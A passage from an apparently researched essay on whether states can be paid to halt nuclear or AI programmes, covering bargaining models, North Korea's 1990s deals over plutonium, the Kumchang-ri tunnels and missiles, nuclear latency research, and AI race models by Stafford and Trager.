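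The cost of building may matter more. Benson and Wen's state spends its 0.2 and never gets it back, whereas chips have other uses and can be resold. If the invented government bought its 100,000 chips for $3 billion and could resell them for $2 billion, the bluff would cost it about $1 billion plus buildings and power, and it would profit from any larger payment. A payer could prevent this by taking the chips as part of the deal.

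The same problem arises in the running example. If the payer offers 10 to any state that has shown inspectors a data centre, a pretender gains 8 from the deal before construction costs, so it will build a convincing data centre whenever it can do so for less than 8. Inspectors could then truthfully report that the data centre exists, and the payer would still be paying 10 for restraint worth 1.

The assumption of verified disarmament also fits AI poorly. In Benson and Wen's games, the weapon is gone once the state accepts, and the payer knows it. Inspectors can count chips and watch a data centre close, but a trained model is a file that someone can copy, and the engineers still know what they learned. A state that had sold one programme might rebuild it for much less than the original cost. That would weaken the payer's reason to pay the full price and give the state a cheap way to seek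 a second payment. A frontier programme could also do harm before the sale, through an accident or a stolen model, whereas the weapons in the 2012 game are harmless to the payer if it buys them in time.

Both theories also include only one payer and one state. Many governments would benefit if a dangerous AI programme stopped, and each would prefer that another paid for it. Rivalry between payers could instead raise the price if the United States and China each feared that the state would otherwise work with the other. If a payer bought out one pretender's data centre for a sensible-looking 10, every government with cheap electricity would also learn how much it might be paid for a data centre.

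The payer may be in a stronger position with AI than in these models, where its alternative to paying is war. War is so expensive that states in the models can often count on being paid. A coalition that controls the supply of advanced chips could cut a state off at much lower cost, and might not need to pay at all. This threat would work better against a state that still needed to buy chips than against one that had stockpiled them, so a state that expected such a policy would have reason to buy early.

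Spaniel's deals depend on the state's continued ability to build. A state that stopped its nuclear programme could return to much the same technology ten years later. The AI frontier keeps moving, so a state that stopped work for a few years might be unable to catch up, and the payer could then stop paying. A serious state that foresaw this would want all its money at the start, or enough chips and researchers left to keep its threat believable. The second demand closely resembles what a state planning to cheat would ask for.

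## What was North Korea paid for, and how much was real?

Benson and Wen applied their models to North Korea, which spent much of the 1990s bargaining with the United States over its weapons. North Korea offered to freeze its plutonium reactors, stop exporting missiles and let Americans inspect a site inside a hollow mountain. The reactors and missiles were real. The site was empty, but North Korea had never said otherwise. It denied that the site was nuclear and asked for $300 million to allow the inspection.

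When a state charges for proof, other governments already suspect it has a programme, and they pay for the chance to find out. This differs from exaggerating because the state doesn't falsely claim to have one.

### The Agreed Framework

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said came from 89 defective fuel rods. By late 1993 American intelligence agencies put the amount at about 12 kilograms, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chronology of U.S.–North Korean Missile Diplomacy* (2000). That was more than a hundred times the declared amount and enough for at least one or two weapons. When the International Atomic Energy Agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. It understated how much plutonium it had made because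 the truth would have shown that it had broken its promises, but it did not hide its reactors.

In May 1994 North Korea began unloading spent fuel, which can yield plutonium for bombs, from its working reactor with no inspectors present. Former US president Jimmy Carter negotiated a freeze in June, and on 21 October the United States and North Korea adopted the Agreed Framework. North Korea would freeze its plutonium facilities at once and dismantle them later. In return, an international consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), would build it two light-water reactors, which are less suited to making weapons material. North Korea would also get 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was ready.

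Washington was paying to stop North Korea's plutonium production. The oil was formally compensation for the energy that North Korea lost through the freeze, according to the text of the *Agreed Framework* in the Peace Agreements Database, but most of this energy did not yet exist. KEDO lists one working reactor of 5 megawatts and two unfinished ones of 50 and 200 megawatts, so the compensation assumed that North Korea would have finished both. The two promised replacements, at 1,000 megawatts each, would have had almost eight times the capacity of all three.

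North Korea was paid to freeze a real capability. In November 1994 inspectors confirmed that construction had stopped and that the frozen facilities were not running. But the United States began paying without settling the older doubt about whether North Korea already had a bomb. The deal required North Korea to let inspectors account for all its nuclear material only "eventually", according to GAO's *U.S. Bilateral Food Assistance to North Korea Had Mixed Results* (2000), a report by the audit office of the US Congress.

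### The tunnels at Kumchang-ri

In August 1998 news broke that American satellites had photographed thousands of workers digging into a mountain at Kumchang-ri (also spelled Kumchang-ni), about 40 kilometres from the frozen reactor at Yongbyon. According to NTI's *Geumchang-ri Underground Facility*, the military crew that had built Yongbyon was working there, and some analysts thought the site's dams and pipeline would cool a reactor.

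The most alarming claims came from outside North Korea. The Federation of American Scientists' *Kumchangni* quotes a South Korean opposition politician who said that North Korea would soon have enough plutonium for eight to ten weapons a year. In *North Korea's Underground Construction*, Quinones (1998), who had worked on North Korea at the State Department, blamed the press reports on leaks by American intelligence officials who wanted to influence the policy debate. In November the White House (1998) acknowledged that it had suspicions about the site but no conclusive evidence.

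That month an American envoy, Charles Kartman, spent two days in Pyongyang asking for access. The North Koreans demanded compensation and he refused, the Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea Bars U.S. Access to Suspected Nuclear Site* reported. The Christian Science Monitor's *Sanctions or not, North Korea holds the cards* put the demand at $300 million.

In December North Korea reportedly dropped its demand for cash and said it would take food and other benefits instead. An unnamed senior American official said that North Korea's agreement in principle to an inspection "suggests that there probably isn't anything there", according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 15 December, 1998* (1998). But in late January a North Korean spokesman again asked for $300 million in cash or "something" equivalent, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report 29 January, 1999* (1999).

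The two governments agreed on 16 March 1999 that North Korea would give the Americans "satisfactory access", with a first visit in May and more later. The United States would "take a step to improve political and economic relations" by starting a project to grow more potatoes. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Reach Agreement On Suspect Site Inspection* adds that North Korea had reportedly asked for a million tons of food.

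Fourteen Americans arrived on 18 May and spent three days at the site. They measured and filmed every underground area, according to the State Department statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Verdict on North Korean Facility* (1999). Almost all the tunnels were bare rock, and nobody seemed to have installed any equipment. The State Department concluded that the site held no plutonium reactor or reprocessing plant, finished or unfinished. It was the wrong size and shape for a reactor, although it could later house a nuclear facility with substantial changes. A second team found the site unchanged in May 2000.

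Sceptics pointed out that North Korea had had months to clear the site, and that satellite images had shown more vehicles and people there before the visit. The State Department replied that the digging was not far enough along for anyone to bring in nuclear equipment. The bare rock makes this fairly convincing for a reactor, but it rules out other uses less firmly. NTI reports a defector's claim that the tunnels ventilated a uranium plant some 30 kilometres away, though this is weak evidence because it comes from a Chinese debriefing later translated into Korean.

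North Korea's official news agency called the site "nothing but an empty tunnel" and said the visit had embarrassed the United States, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Reassured on Suspect Site as Perry Visits North Korea* (1999).

### What the inspection cost

Secretary of State Madeleine Albright denied that the United States had agreed to any compensation for access to the site, and her department said that it gave food only in response to need. But in December, American officials speaking off the record had clearly connected the food with access, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., N. Korea Move Closer on Site Access*. Benjamin Gilman, the Republican who chaired the House committee on foreign relations, said that the deal smacked of "food-for-access" and put the food given in exchange at almost 600,000 tons. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korea to Open Suspected Arms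 Site to the U.S* (1999) reported both his charge and the denial. American officials told GAO that the North Koreans saw the project partly as something they had received for allowing the inspection.

The project was small. It combined 100,000 tons of American food for labourers on public works with 1,000 tons of seed potatoes from a group of American charities. GAO puts the budget at about $27 million, including roughly $1 million for the potatoes. The potatoes were planted five or six weeks late, and then a typhoon struck. In midsummer the charities had hoped for a harvest of at least 8,400 tons, but they got about 3,000, mostly in poor condition.

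Much more food arrived by other routes. On 17 May, the day before the inspectors arrived, Albright announced another 400,000 tons in response to a United Nations appeal. This brought the American total for the year to 600,000 tons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Says N. Korea Site Nuclear Free; Perry Visits Pyongyang*. NTI, relying on the South Korean press, values that amount at about $300 million, which would mean North Korea got its full price. That valuation is probably too high. *Foreign Assistance to North Korea* (Manyin and Nikitin, 2014), a study for Congress, counts 695,194 tons in the 1999 fiscal year, worth $222.1 million. At the same price per ton, 600,000 tons would be worth about $192 million.

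Some of this food would have gone to North Korea anyway, because its people were starving. Comparing the 1999 fiscal year with the years before and after can give a rough estimate of the rest.

| Fiscal year | American food aid (tons) | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 200,000 | $72.9 million |
| 1999 | 695,194 | $222.1 million |
| 2000 | 265,000 | $74.3 million |

The 1999 figure is almost $150 million above the average of the other two. That is a generous estimate of what North Korea earned from the tunnels, because the United Nations was also appealing for food and some of what Washington pledged in 1998 arrived late. If only the potato and food-for-work project counts, the estimate is $27 million. North Korea therefore seems to have received between about a tenth and half of what it first asked for.

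It is less obvious why Washington paid even that. By March 1999 both the administration and its critics expected the inspectors to find nothing, because they thought North Korea would not have opened the site if it had something to hide there. If they were right, Washington could have inferred from the offer of access alone that the site was empty.

But an inference would not have satisfied Congress, which had made $35 million for North Korea's fuel oil conditional on the president certifying that the North was not doing nuclear work outside the 1994 deal. Without an inspection, the Agreed Framework might have collapsed. In the running example, suppose the payer has already bought a serious state's restraint for 20, and each gains 10 from the deal. If a rumour about an empty tunnel is about to end the deal, the payer would pay up to another 10 to disprove it. The state would open the tunnel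 for nothing if it had to, since it would also lose 10. The price of an inspection depends on which of them is more afraid of losing the deal, and North Korea's retreat from $300 million suggests that it was worried too.

### Missile exports

North Korea openly sold missiles abroad. When it first discussed these sales with the United States in April 1996, it reportedly asked to be compensated for the income it would lose by stopping. In 1998 it wanted $500 million. By March 1999, seven months after firing a rocket over Japan, it was reportedly asking for $3 billion over three years, and in July 2000 it repeated a demand for $1 billion a year. The American negotiator, Robert Einhorn, replied that North Korea should not get cash for stopping something it shouldn't be doing in the first place (Wagner, *U.S.-North Korea Missile, Terrorism Talks Resume*). The United States offered to relax sanctions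 instead.

The State Department estimated that missile sales had earned North Korea nearly $1 billion in the previous decade, according to the Wisconsin Project's *North Korea Missile Update* (2000). On that estimate, North Korea's demand for about $1 billion a year was ten times its annual income from missiles. South Korea's government had a much higher figure, about $500 million a year for Scud missiles alone, which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea’s Missile Trade and Developments* quotes from 1996. The demand was still twice that annual Scud income.

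North Korea's missiles were real, but it was probably exaggerating its loss, like the serious state in the running example that would settle for 10 and asks for 25. The price may also have been high because North Korea opened with a number it did not expect to get, or because it was counting future earnings from the rockets, which Kim Jong-il, the North Korean leader, said could reach billions. He also suggested to a group of South Korean media executives that the United States might launch two or three North Korean satellites a year instead, at a cost of about $900 million, according to SpaceDaily's *North Korea Demands US Compensation To End Missile Program* (2000). He reportedly told them that he had made a similar offer to Russia's president as a joke.

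North Korea never got the money. In September 1999, however, it agreed to stop testing long-range missiles while talks continued, and the United States agreed to lift some sanctions. This cost the United States far less than $1 billion a year, but the agreement covered only tests, so North Korea could keep its missiles and keep selling them.

### Hidden enrichment

While North Korea was negotiating over plutonium, missiles and tunnels, it was also working on enriched uranium, which can fuel a nuclear weapon without a plutonium reactor. It had promised South Korea in 1991 that it would not have enrichment plants. As early as March 1999, a critic of the tunnel deal pointed to reports that North Korea was working on centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium (CBS News, *N. Korea*, 1999).

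In autumn 2002, North Korea reportedly admitted to American officials that it had a secret uranium programme. It first denied having said so, then acknowledged the programme when the Americans produced new evidence, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. KEDO stopped supplying oil. In December, North Korea announced it would restart its frozen facilities and expelled the inspectors. In January 2003, it announced its withdrawal from the NPT.

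By then the other side had fallen behind too. KEDO was often late with the oil and still owed 109,000 tons at the end of 1998. It signed the main contract for the reactors only in December 1999, more than five years after the deal. The first reactor was due in 2003 but was unlikely to run before 2008. The project collapsed in 2006, and North Korea later demanded $5.7 billion in compensation, according to The Korea Times' *NK demands $5.7 bil. over failed energy project* (2011).

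| | What North Korea asked for | What it received | What was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium freeze, 1994–2002 | Reactors, oil and better relations | Oil, for which the United States paid about $400 million, but no finished reactor | Real capability, with past production understated |
| Access to Kumchang-ri, 1998–99 | $300 million | Food and potatoes worth perhaps $27–150 million | A sale of doubt about empty tunnels |
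| End to missile exports, 1996–2000 | Up to $1 billion a year | No cash | Real capability, with the loss probably exaggerated |
| Uranium enrichment, revealed in 2002 | Nothing, because it was secret | Nothing | Real capability, concealed |

North Korea thus charged for access to an empty site while hiding its enrichment programme, which mattered more. This makes sense if it wanted to keep enriching. It could not sell restraint in that programme without admitting the programme existed, and admitting it would have put the oil at risk.

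### Three accounts of its motives

Gilman and other critics thought that North Korea manufactured crises to extort aid. The tunnels, the missile prices and some of its threats fit this account. In January 1999, for example, North Korea said it had no intention of keeping to the Agreed Framework, and a South Korean spokesman dismissed this as routine talk before a negotiation (Nautilus Institute, *NAPSNet Daily Report 12 January, 1999*, 1999). If this account is right, a payer could have ignored many of these crises and threats.

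Sigal (1998), in *For Sale*, argued that North Korea was bargaining sincerely. He wrote that it had been willing to trade away its missile exports since 1992 and had gone more than five years without a ballistic missile test before the launch over Japan. In his account, it answered each American delay with a step of its own and generally kept its side of a bargain as long as the United States did. He counted the work at Kumchang-ri as one of these steps, since any reactor there would have taken years to build, giving Washington plenty of time to respond. But according to NTI, satellites had photographed tunnels and pipelines at the site in 1989. If so, North Korea cannot have started digging in response to late oil deliveries in the 1990s, though it may have sped up the work. The uranium programme, which became public four years after Sigal wrote, is also hard to reconcile with his claim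 that North Korea kept its bargains.

The third account is that North Korea took the payments and went on building. A speaker at a hearing of the U.S. House of Representatives said that it was using the Agreed Framework as cover for its real goal of being able to hit the United States with nuclear weapons by the end of the century. The enrichment programme supports the claim that the agreement was a cover, but the date was badly wrong. North Korea also gave up a lot for that cover by leaving its plutonium reactor idle for about eight years. The Clinton administration argued that North Korea would have made much more plutonium in that time without the agreement.

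North Korea tested a nuclear device in 2006, 2009 and 2013, and several times since. The tests show that there was a weapons programme behind the threats, but North Korea could still have been bluffing about whether the tunnels were nuclear and about the missile prices.

The nuclear tests weaken Sigal's account less than one might expect. The first came four years after the oil stopped, and a state that had been willing to trade would also have had reason to build once the trade was off. But later deals collapsed too, and although each collapse has its own excuses, the repetition is harder to reconcile with his account. In 2007 North Korea agreed to freeze and disable its plutonium facilities again, and by the end of 2008 the United States had shipped the 200,000 tons of oil it had promised. In 2009 North Korea launched a rocket, left the talks when the United Nations condemned the launch,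 and tested its second device. In February 2012 it agreed to stop testing, and the United States announced 240,000 tons of food. Less than three weeks later North Korea said it would launch a satellite, although American officials had reportedly warned that this would break the agreement.

The tests fit the third account most easily, but they do not prove that North Korea had decided in 1994 to keep a bomb whatever it was offered. It may have been ready to sell its plutonium while developing uranium as insurance, in case the Americans defaulted or the next president cancelled the deal. It would then have faced the commitment problem that Fearon described, and to outsiders it would have looked much like a cheat. The National Security Archive, which has published declassified American records of these years, blames deep mutual distrust together with North Korean intransigence and deception.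 That is consistent with both accounts, and the evidence is probably not enough to decide between them. Only North Korean records could show what offer, if any, would have ended the uranium programme as well.

### What the case says about bluffing

North Korea asked for $300 million to open the Kumchang-ri site and opened it for at most half that. This is an unusually clear example of the gap between what a state asks for and what it will accept. The missile talks don't allow the same comparison, because nobody paid.

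It is much less clear whether North Korea meant to create the suspicion. A government that wanted to be paid for removing a doubt would refuse for months to explain a guarded site, but so would one with an ordinary military secret, and North Korea did say that the site had to do with national security. It may have noticed in the autumn of 1998 that the Americans were frightened of a tunnel and asked to be paid to remove that fear. The payer faces the same problem either way, but ending payments would help only if the scare was planned, since losing the reward would not deter a state that never planned it.

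North Korea had a real nuclear programme, so the case also doesn't show a payer being fooled by a state with none. Washington expected the tunnels to be empty, but it could hardly dismiss the suspicion because North Korea had a plutonium reactor 40 kilometres away, at Yongbyon, and had already lied about its output. The invented government with a few hundred chips has nothing comparable. Whether it could be paid because others are unsure what it has depends on how much real capability a state needs before anyone will pay. One case can't settle that, but the political scientist Tristan Volpe has studied the question by comparing several countries. Gilman's fear that other governments would start charging for their compliance also needs evidence from elsewhere.

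## How advanced must a programme be before anyone pays?

Research on nuclear bargaining and on AI races suggests that a more advanced programme, though more alarming, does not always earn a state more for its restraint. Other governments can ignore a state that has almost nothing, or stop it from buying what it needs. A state close to success has their attention but struggles to convince them that it would really stop. The invented government with a few hundred chips might therefore be too weak to be paid for restraint, and it could also lose any payment by exaggerating too much.

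### Threats and promises

A state has nuclear latency when it has the technical capacity to build a nuclear weapon but hasn't built one. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, argues that a state bargaining with its latency has to convince others that it will build a bomb if they refuse its demands and that it won't if they agree. Each step towards a bomb makes the threat easier to believe and the promise harder, so the state's bargaining position is best partway to a bomb. Volpe finds that this point consistently matches the ability to produce fissile material, the enriched uranium or plutonium at the core of a bomb.

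His doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015), sets the limits of this range. A state enters it when it can enrich uranium or separate plutonium from spent reactor fuel, which few countries have managed. It leaves the range when it has enough material for one bomb or could make that much at short notice. After that, other governments demand deeper cuts and more intrusive inspections before they will believe a promise, because they would have little time to react if the state broke it. The programme also becomes harder to give up because scientists, officials and officers at home now have a stake in it.

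A threat made too early can backfire. In 1975 South Korea wanted American troops to stay, but it had only contracts to buy a reactor and a reprocessing plant from France. The United States threatened to reconsider the whole security relationship, and South Korea cancelled the French contract.

Volpe sorts eleven episodes by how far the state had got and how believable its promise was.

| | Believable promise | Weak promise |
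|---|---|---|
| Able to make fissile material | Deal: Italy (1960s), West Germany (1969), Japan (1972), North Korea (1994), Libya (2003) | Deadlock: Japan (1964), North Korea (1993), Iran (2005) |
| Close to a bomb | Deal at high cost: Iran (2013) | Sanctions: North Korea (2006), Iran (2009) |

The pattern fits the theory but rests on few cases. Only three episodes involve programmes close to a bomb, all in two countries hostile to the United States. Three of the five states in the top left were American allies, whose promises Washington had other reasons to believe. Latency also can't explain why Japan and North Korea failed and then succeeded at much the same technical stage. Volpe argues that their promises improved, but it is hard to judge the strength of a promise without being swayed by whether the other side accepted it. North Korea's place in the top row is also doubtful, since American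 intelligence estimated in 1993 that it already had enough plutonium for a bomb.

### Japan, West Germany and Iran

Japan offers the best comparison because it made the same demand before and after it had the technology. After the Second World War the United States kept control of Okinawa, where it had a major military base, and of other Pacific islands. In 1957 Prime Minister Nobusuke Kishi asked for them back and told his cabinet that nuclear weapons would be acceptable for self-defence. Japan's nuclear energy programme was then a year old and depended almost entirely on foreign help. The treaty he signed in 1960 left the islands under American control.

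By 1964 Japan had several research reactors, had separated small amounts of plutonium in laboratories and was planning a commercial reprocessing plant. China tested its first bomb that October. Within three months Prime Minister Eisaku Sato told the American ambassador that it was "only common sense for Japan to have nuclear weapons". He then raised China's bomb and Okinawa together in a meeting with President Johnson, but said that arming was not Japan's policy. In 1967 the United States agreed to return the Bonin Islands. Japan declined to sign the NPT when it opened for signature in 1968. In November 1969 President Nixon agreed to return Okinawa, and Japan signed the treaty less than three months later.

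Sato probably had no wish to carry out the threat he was selling. Japan lived on trade, bought its uranium abroad and relied on American protection, so American analysts thought it unlikely to build a bomb within a few years. They were less sure about later governments. In the running example's terms, Japan had the capability of a serious state but an intention closer to a pretender's. Its dependence on other countries made its threat doubtful, but it also made Japan's promise believable, because foreign suppliers could punish it for breaking the treaty.

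Japan fits the technical threshold less neatly. Construction of its reprocessing plant began only in 1971 and the plant opened in 1977, so Japan struck its bargain before it could produce plutonium on any scale. Volpe counts Japan as past the threshold in the mid-1960s because it had French designs and a very good chance of success. Washington had other reasons to give way. It wanted to keep its base and the alliance, and it asked for more Japanese defence spending and lower textile exports in the same negotiations. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara had told Sato in 1967 that the islands were bound to return to Japan, so the nuclear threat may only have brought the date forward.

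West Germany fits the timing but gained less. *Leveraging Latency* (Volpe 2023) makes it one of four main cases, with Japan, North Korea and Iran, and dates its success to 1969, the year it began enriching uranium. It opened a pilot reprocessing plant in 1971. West Germany demanded a list of concessions from Moscow in exchange for signing the NPT, and it obtained some minor ones from Washington. Such small concessions are weak evidence that latency achieved much.

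Iran passed through the best range without a lasting deal. Between 2003 and 2005, when its enrichment programme was still small, European governments offered it security assurances to see whether it would freeze and then eliminate its sensitive work, but the talks failed. By 2009 Iran could quickly enrich enough uranium for a bomb. It accepted and then rejected a plan to swap its enriched uranium for reactor fuel, and the United States pushed for more sanctions. Yet in November 2013 it got an interim deal. Volpe blames the early failure on shifts in policy between rival factions in Tehran, and credits the later deal to sanctions and a change in domestic politics. If he is right, politics mattered more than latency in determining when Iran could get a deal.

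### Early deals and late deals

Bas and Coe (2018) argue in *Give Peace a (Second) Chance* that deals are most likely when a programme is rudimentary or when others believe it is nearing success, but not in between. This makes Iran's late deal look less odd. A late deal has to be more generous than an early one, so a state that expects a late deal will refuse an early one and carry on with its programme. Deals of either kind are possible only if damaging conflict would happen without them.

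An earlier paper by Bas and Coe, *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), describes that conflict. A rival watches the programme and attacks only once success seems imminent. Because the rival sees progress imperfectly, it may act too late or attack a programme less advanced than it thought.

An example with invented numbers shows how the stages can differ. Suppose a new programme has one chance in four of getting close to a bomb, and the state loses 1 by pursuing it. Once close, the state finishes the bomb in secret half the time, which is worth 28 to it. Otherwise the payer notices and attacks, and the state loses 12. Getting close is therefore worth 8 on average, and starting out is worth 8/4 − 1 = 1.

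The payer can now offer a state money in advance to stop its programme. If the state took the money and carried on, it would face sanctions that cost it 1.5. Other countries would join these sanctions only because the state had broken a promise. If the programme were near completion and inspectors were in place, the state would face an immediate attack instead.

| Stage | Chance of getting close | Value of carrying on without a deal | Gain from breaking a deal | Does a deal hold? |
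|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 in 4 | 1 | 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 | Yes |
| Halfway | 1 in 2 | 8/2 − 0.5 = 3.5 | 3.5 − 1.5 = 2 | No |
| Late | Already close | 8 | −12 | Yes |

Halfway through the programme, sanctions are too weak to make the state keep its promise, and the payer is not yet willing to fight over a programme that may still fail. At the end, the threat of attack is strong enough, but the payer must offer at least 8 to match the value of the state's gamble, whereas an early deal needed only a little over 1.

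Expecting a generous late deal can also prevent an early one. If the payer would rather pay 12 at the last moment than go to war, a new programme is worth 12/4 − 1 = 2 to the state, which will then refuse any early offer below 2. A higher offer fails too, because the state would gain 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 by breaking the deal, even after sanctions. The same sanctions were enough to deter it when it expected war at the last moment instead of a payment.

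Bas and Coe tested their predictions against past deals over states' nuclear programmes and found support for them. Few such deals exist, and anyone who uses them as evidence has to judge what one government believed at the time about another's progress. Sanctions offer some separate evidence about partly developed programmes. According to *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), sanctions have failed since the late 1970s to halt programmes already under way, although they have deterred other states from starting one.

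Spaniel's model of yearly payments has no such gap in the middle, because a state that built would lose all its future payments. In the example above, sanctions were the payer's only recourse because it had already paid.

Volpe expects a state with an advanced programme to make burdensome commitments for modest rewards, whereas Bas and Coe expect it to get better terms. Iran's experience partly supports both views, and suggests that better terms may not make up for the harm a state suffers while waiting for them. European governments had first wanted Iran to give up enrichment, but the deals of 2013 and 2015 let it keep some. To get those terms, it endured years of sanctions. The United States then left the 2015 deal in 2018, and joined Israel in bombing Iranian nuclear sites in 2025. An interim agreement in June 2026 left the fate of the programme to be negotiated, according to the Carnegie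 Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/18/26* (2026).

Trading away a programme early can also be dangerous. Libya gave up its centrifuges in 2003 in return for relief from sanctions, and NATO-backed rebels overthrew its leader eight years later. The Dutch think tank HCSS (2025) lists Libya among the cases where it argues current incentives reward proliferators and endanger states that comply.

### The gap between leader and laggard

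In AI, what a state can sell depends on how far it is behind the leader. *The IAEA Solution*, a draft paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), models two states racing towards a decisive breakthrough, which it calls transformative AI. In each period a state can pay to do research, which may produce a discovery and may cause an accident that harms both states. Ordinary discoveries bring immediate benefits. One discovery will be the breakthrough, but nobody knows which until a state reaches it. The winner then gets a lasting benefit and the loser suffers lasting harm.

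The two states can avoid the race with a deal. The laggard stops its research, and each time the leader discovers something new, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If either state breaks the deal, they race.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, a researching state has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each new discovery by the leading state has a 10% chance of being the breakthrough. The deal works only when the laggard is exactly two discoveries behind. These probabilities are enough to calculate how often the laggard would win an open race.

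| Laggard's distance behind | Its chance of winning a race | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 discovery | About 35% | The laggard prefers to race |
| 2 discoveries | About 24% | Both accept the deal |
| 3 discoveries | About 17% | The leader prefers to race |

The exact distance depends on the numbers, and in other cases the range is wider. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when ordinary AI discoveries are moderately valuable and a great deal depends on who reaches the breakthrough first. High stakes make the leader more willing to share because it is more afraid of a race. When the penalty for losing falls from 4 to 1 per period in the paper, the leader refuses to share at any distance.

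A distant laggard gives up without being paid if ordinary discoveries are worth little, but if they are worth a lot, no deal works however far behind the laggard is. A leader may still pay a laggard with almost no chance of winning if the laggard's accidents would do enough damage to others. A weak state with a careless laboratory might therefore be able to get paid for restraint, which would give it a reason to make the laboratory sound more careless.

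Sharing technology can persuade a laggard to stop research when money can't. A laggard that accepts cash to stop falls further behind, until the leader no longer needs to pay it. The laggard therefore plans to resume research before that point. The leader foresees this and would stop paying even earlier, so the deal can fail before it begins. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to restart the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word.

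This happens when ordinary discoveries come quickly but the breakthrough is probably a long way off. In other cases only cash works, so Stafford and Trager do not show that sharing is better in general. Access to a model on the leader's own computers would probably work more like cash, because the laggard would learn little about how to build one. The fear that a payer will stop paying also arises in sanctions policy, where the American think tank CNAS (2019) argued that sanctions would remain an effective nonproliferation tool only if countries received the benefits promised for restraint.

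In the model, both states know at the start how large the gap between them is. Stafford and Trager let the laggard do research in secret, and they find that a deal can survive this if the breakthrough is distant or accidents are likely or severe. But they do not consider a laggard that lies about its progress. If a leader shared its technology with a laggard that claimed to be two discoveries behind but was really four behind, it would be giving away knowledge to avert a threat that the laggard did not pose.

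### Is there a threshold in AI?

Fissile material makes a good threshold because every nuclear weapon needs it, few states can produce it, and inspectors can measure it in kilograms. The amount needed for a bomb also stays roughly the same from decade to decade.

Compute is the closest match in AI, but a compute threshold separates states less well. An H100 chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 300 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit that Scher and colleagues propose, in a little over three months. Even the invented government could cross that threshold with the chips it already owns. It would still not be near the frontier, because the largest training runs use hundreds of times more compute. Fewer states could reach a higher threshold, but better training methods would let a state do more while staying below it.

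The ability to manufacture advanced chips is a poor threshold for payment. It is rare and hard to acquire, like the ability to make fissile material, but a state without it can still buy or rent chips. A finished frontier model is also a poor threshold, because a state that has one has already built much of what the payer wanted to prevent.

Stafford and Trager point to a deeper difference, which is that a nearly finished bomb is of little use, whereas a nearly frontier AI model can already earn money and help an army. A state that stops halfway gives up those benefits as well as what it would gain by finishing, so its reservation price rises throughout the programme. Physicists can calculate how much plutonium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much more progress would produce a decisive AI system, so neither the payer nor the state can be sure how close the state is.

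Volpe's trade-off could still apply without a sharp threshold. Whether a promise is believable depends on how quickly a state could finish after breaking it, and how badly others could hurt it in the meantime. Like Japan with its imported uranium, a state that relies on imported chips can run a real programme, but its suppliers can punish it. If it learned to make its own advanced chips, its promise would be harder to believe even if its models were no better.

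### What a state would claim at each stage

A state with almost no programme gains the most by overstating its capability, but it has the least protection if others believe the claim. A potential payer may instead block the state from buying what it still lacks, as happened to South Korea.

A state with an early-stage programme has the best chance of being paid if the payer prefers to act early. *Atomic Inducements* (Volpe, 2017) advises the United States to offer its allies rewards early, because they are likely to work only before a country has built enrichment or reprocessing plants. Volpe thought the approach promising for Saudi Arabia and Jordan but not for the mature programmes of Japan and South Korea. An early deal may therefore suit the payer better than the state. Volpe also warns of a high risk of moral hazard, meaning that the rewards could encourage the behaviour they were meant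 to prevent. States without sensitive technology would have a reason to say they wanted it. In 2015 Saudi Arabia promised to match Iran's enrichment capability, which Volpe reads as an attempt to get a defence treaty and weapons from Washington.

Once a state has a real programme, others can see much of its capability, and the state has more to gain by exaggerating its intentions. Sato did this mostly in private and with deniable hints. He could raise the threat when talks stalled and drop it once he had a deal, without alarming Japan's trading partners or committing himself to building a bomb.

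A state midway through its programme that hopes for a generous late deal has a reason to claim it is nearly finished. This is the most dangerous exaggeration, because a rival that waits until success seems imminent may attack rather than make an offer. The claim might work if the state could convince the payer that it was close enough to deserve the higher price but would still stop.

Claiming too much can lower the price even when nobody attacks. In the running example, stopping the serious state is worth 30 to the payer if the state keeps its promise. If the payer thinks there is a 90% chance of that, it will pay up to 27. Suppose the state then claims to be close to a breakthrough. Stopping it might now be worth 40, but if the payer thinks such an advanced state is only 40% likely to keep its promise, it will pay at most 16. If the state claims that it has already succeeded and trust falls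 to 20%, the payer will offer at most 8, which is less than the 10 the state needs, so there is no deal.

A state that is close to success therefore has reason to understate its progress and stress how easily it could stop. North Korea did something similar when it declared only a fraction of its plutonium. In Stafford and Trager's example, a laggard only one discovery behind would rather race than accept a deal, but it might claim to be two behind, accept the leader's technology and continue its own research in secret. A payer that discounts every boast would still have to worry about a state that claims little progress.

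## Do states overstate their AI programmes today?

Governments boast about their AI programmes mostly by announcing data centres. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia have announced some that are far larger than anything they had running by late 2026. Like the invented government, they have energy and ambitions that outsiders find hard to judge. But neither is known to have exaggerated in order to be paid for restraint. The more obvious purposes of their plans are to obtain American chips, attract foreign investors and depend less on oil.

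### Two Gulf programmes

Companies describe data centres by how much electricity they can use. One gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), would run chips equivalent to about two million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, which tracks construction at a site in Abu Dhabi.

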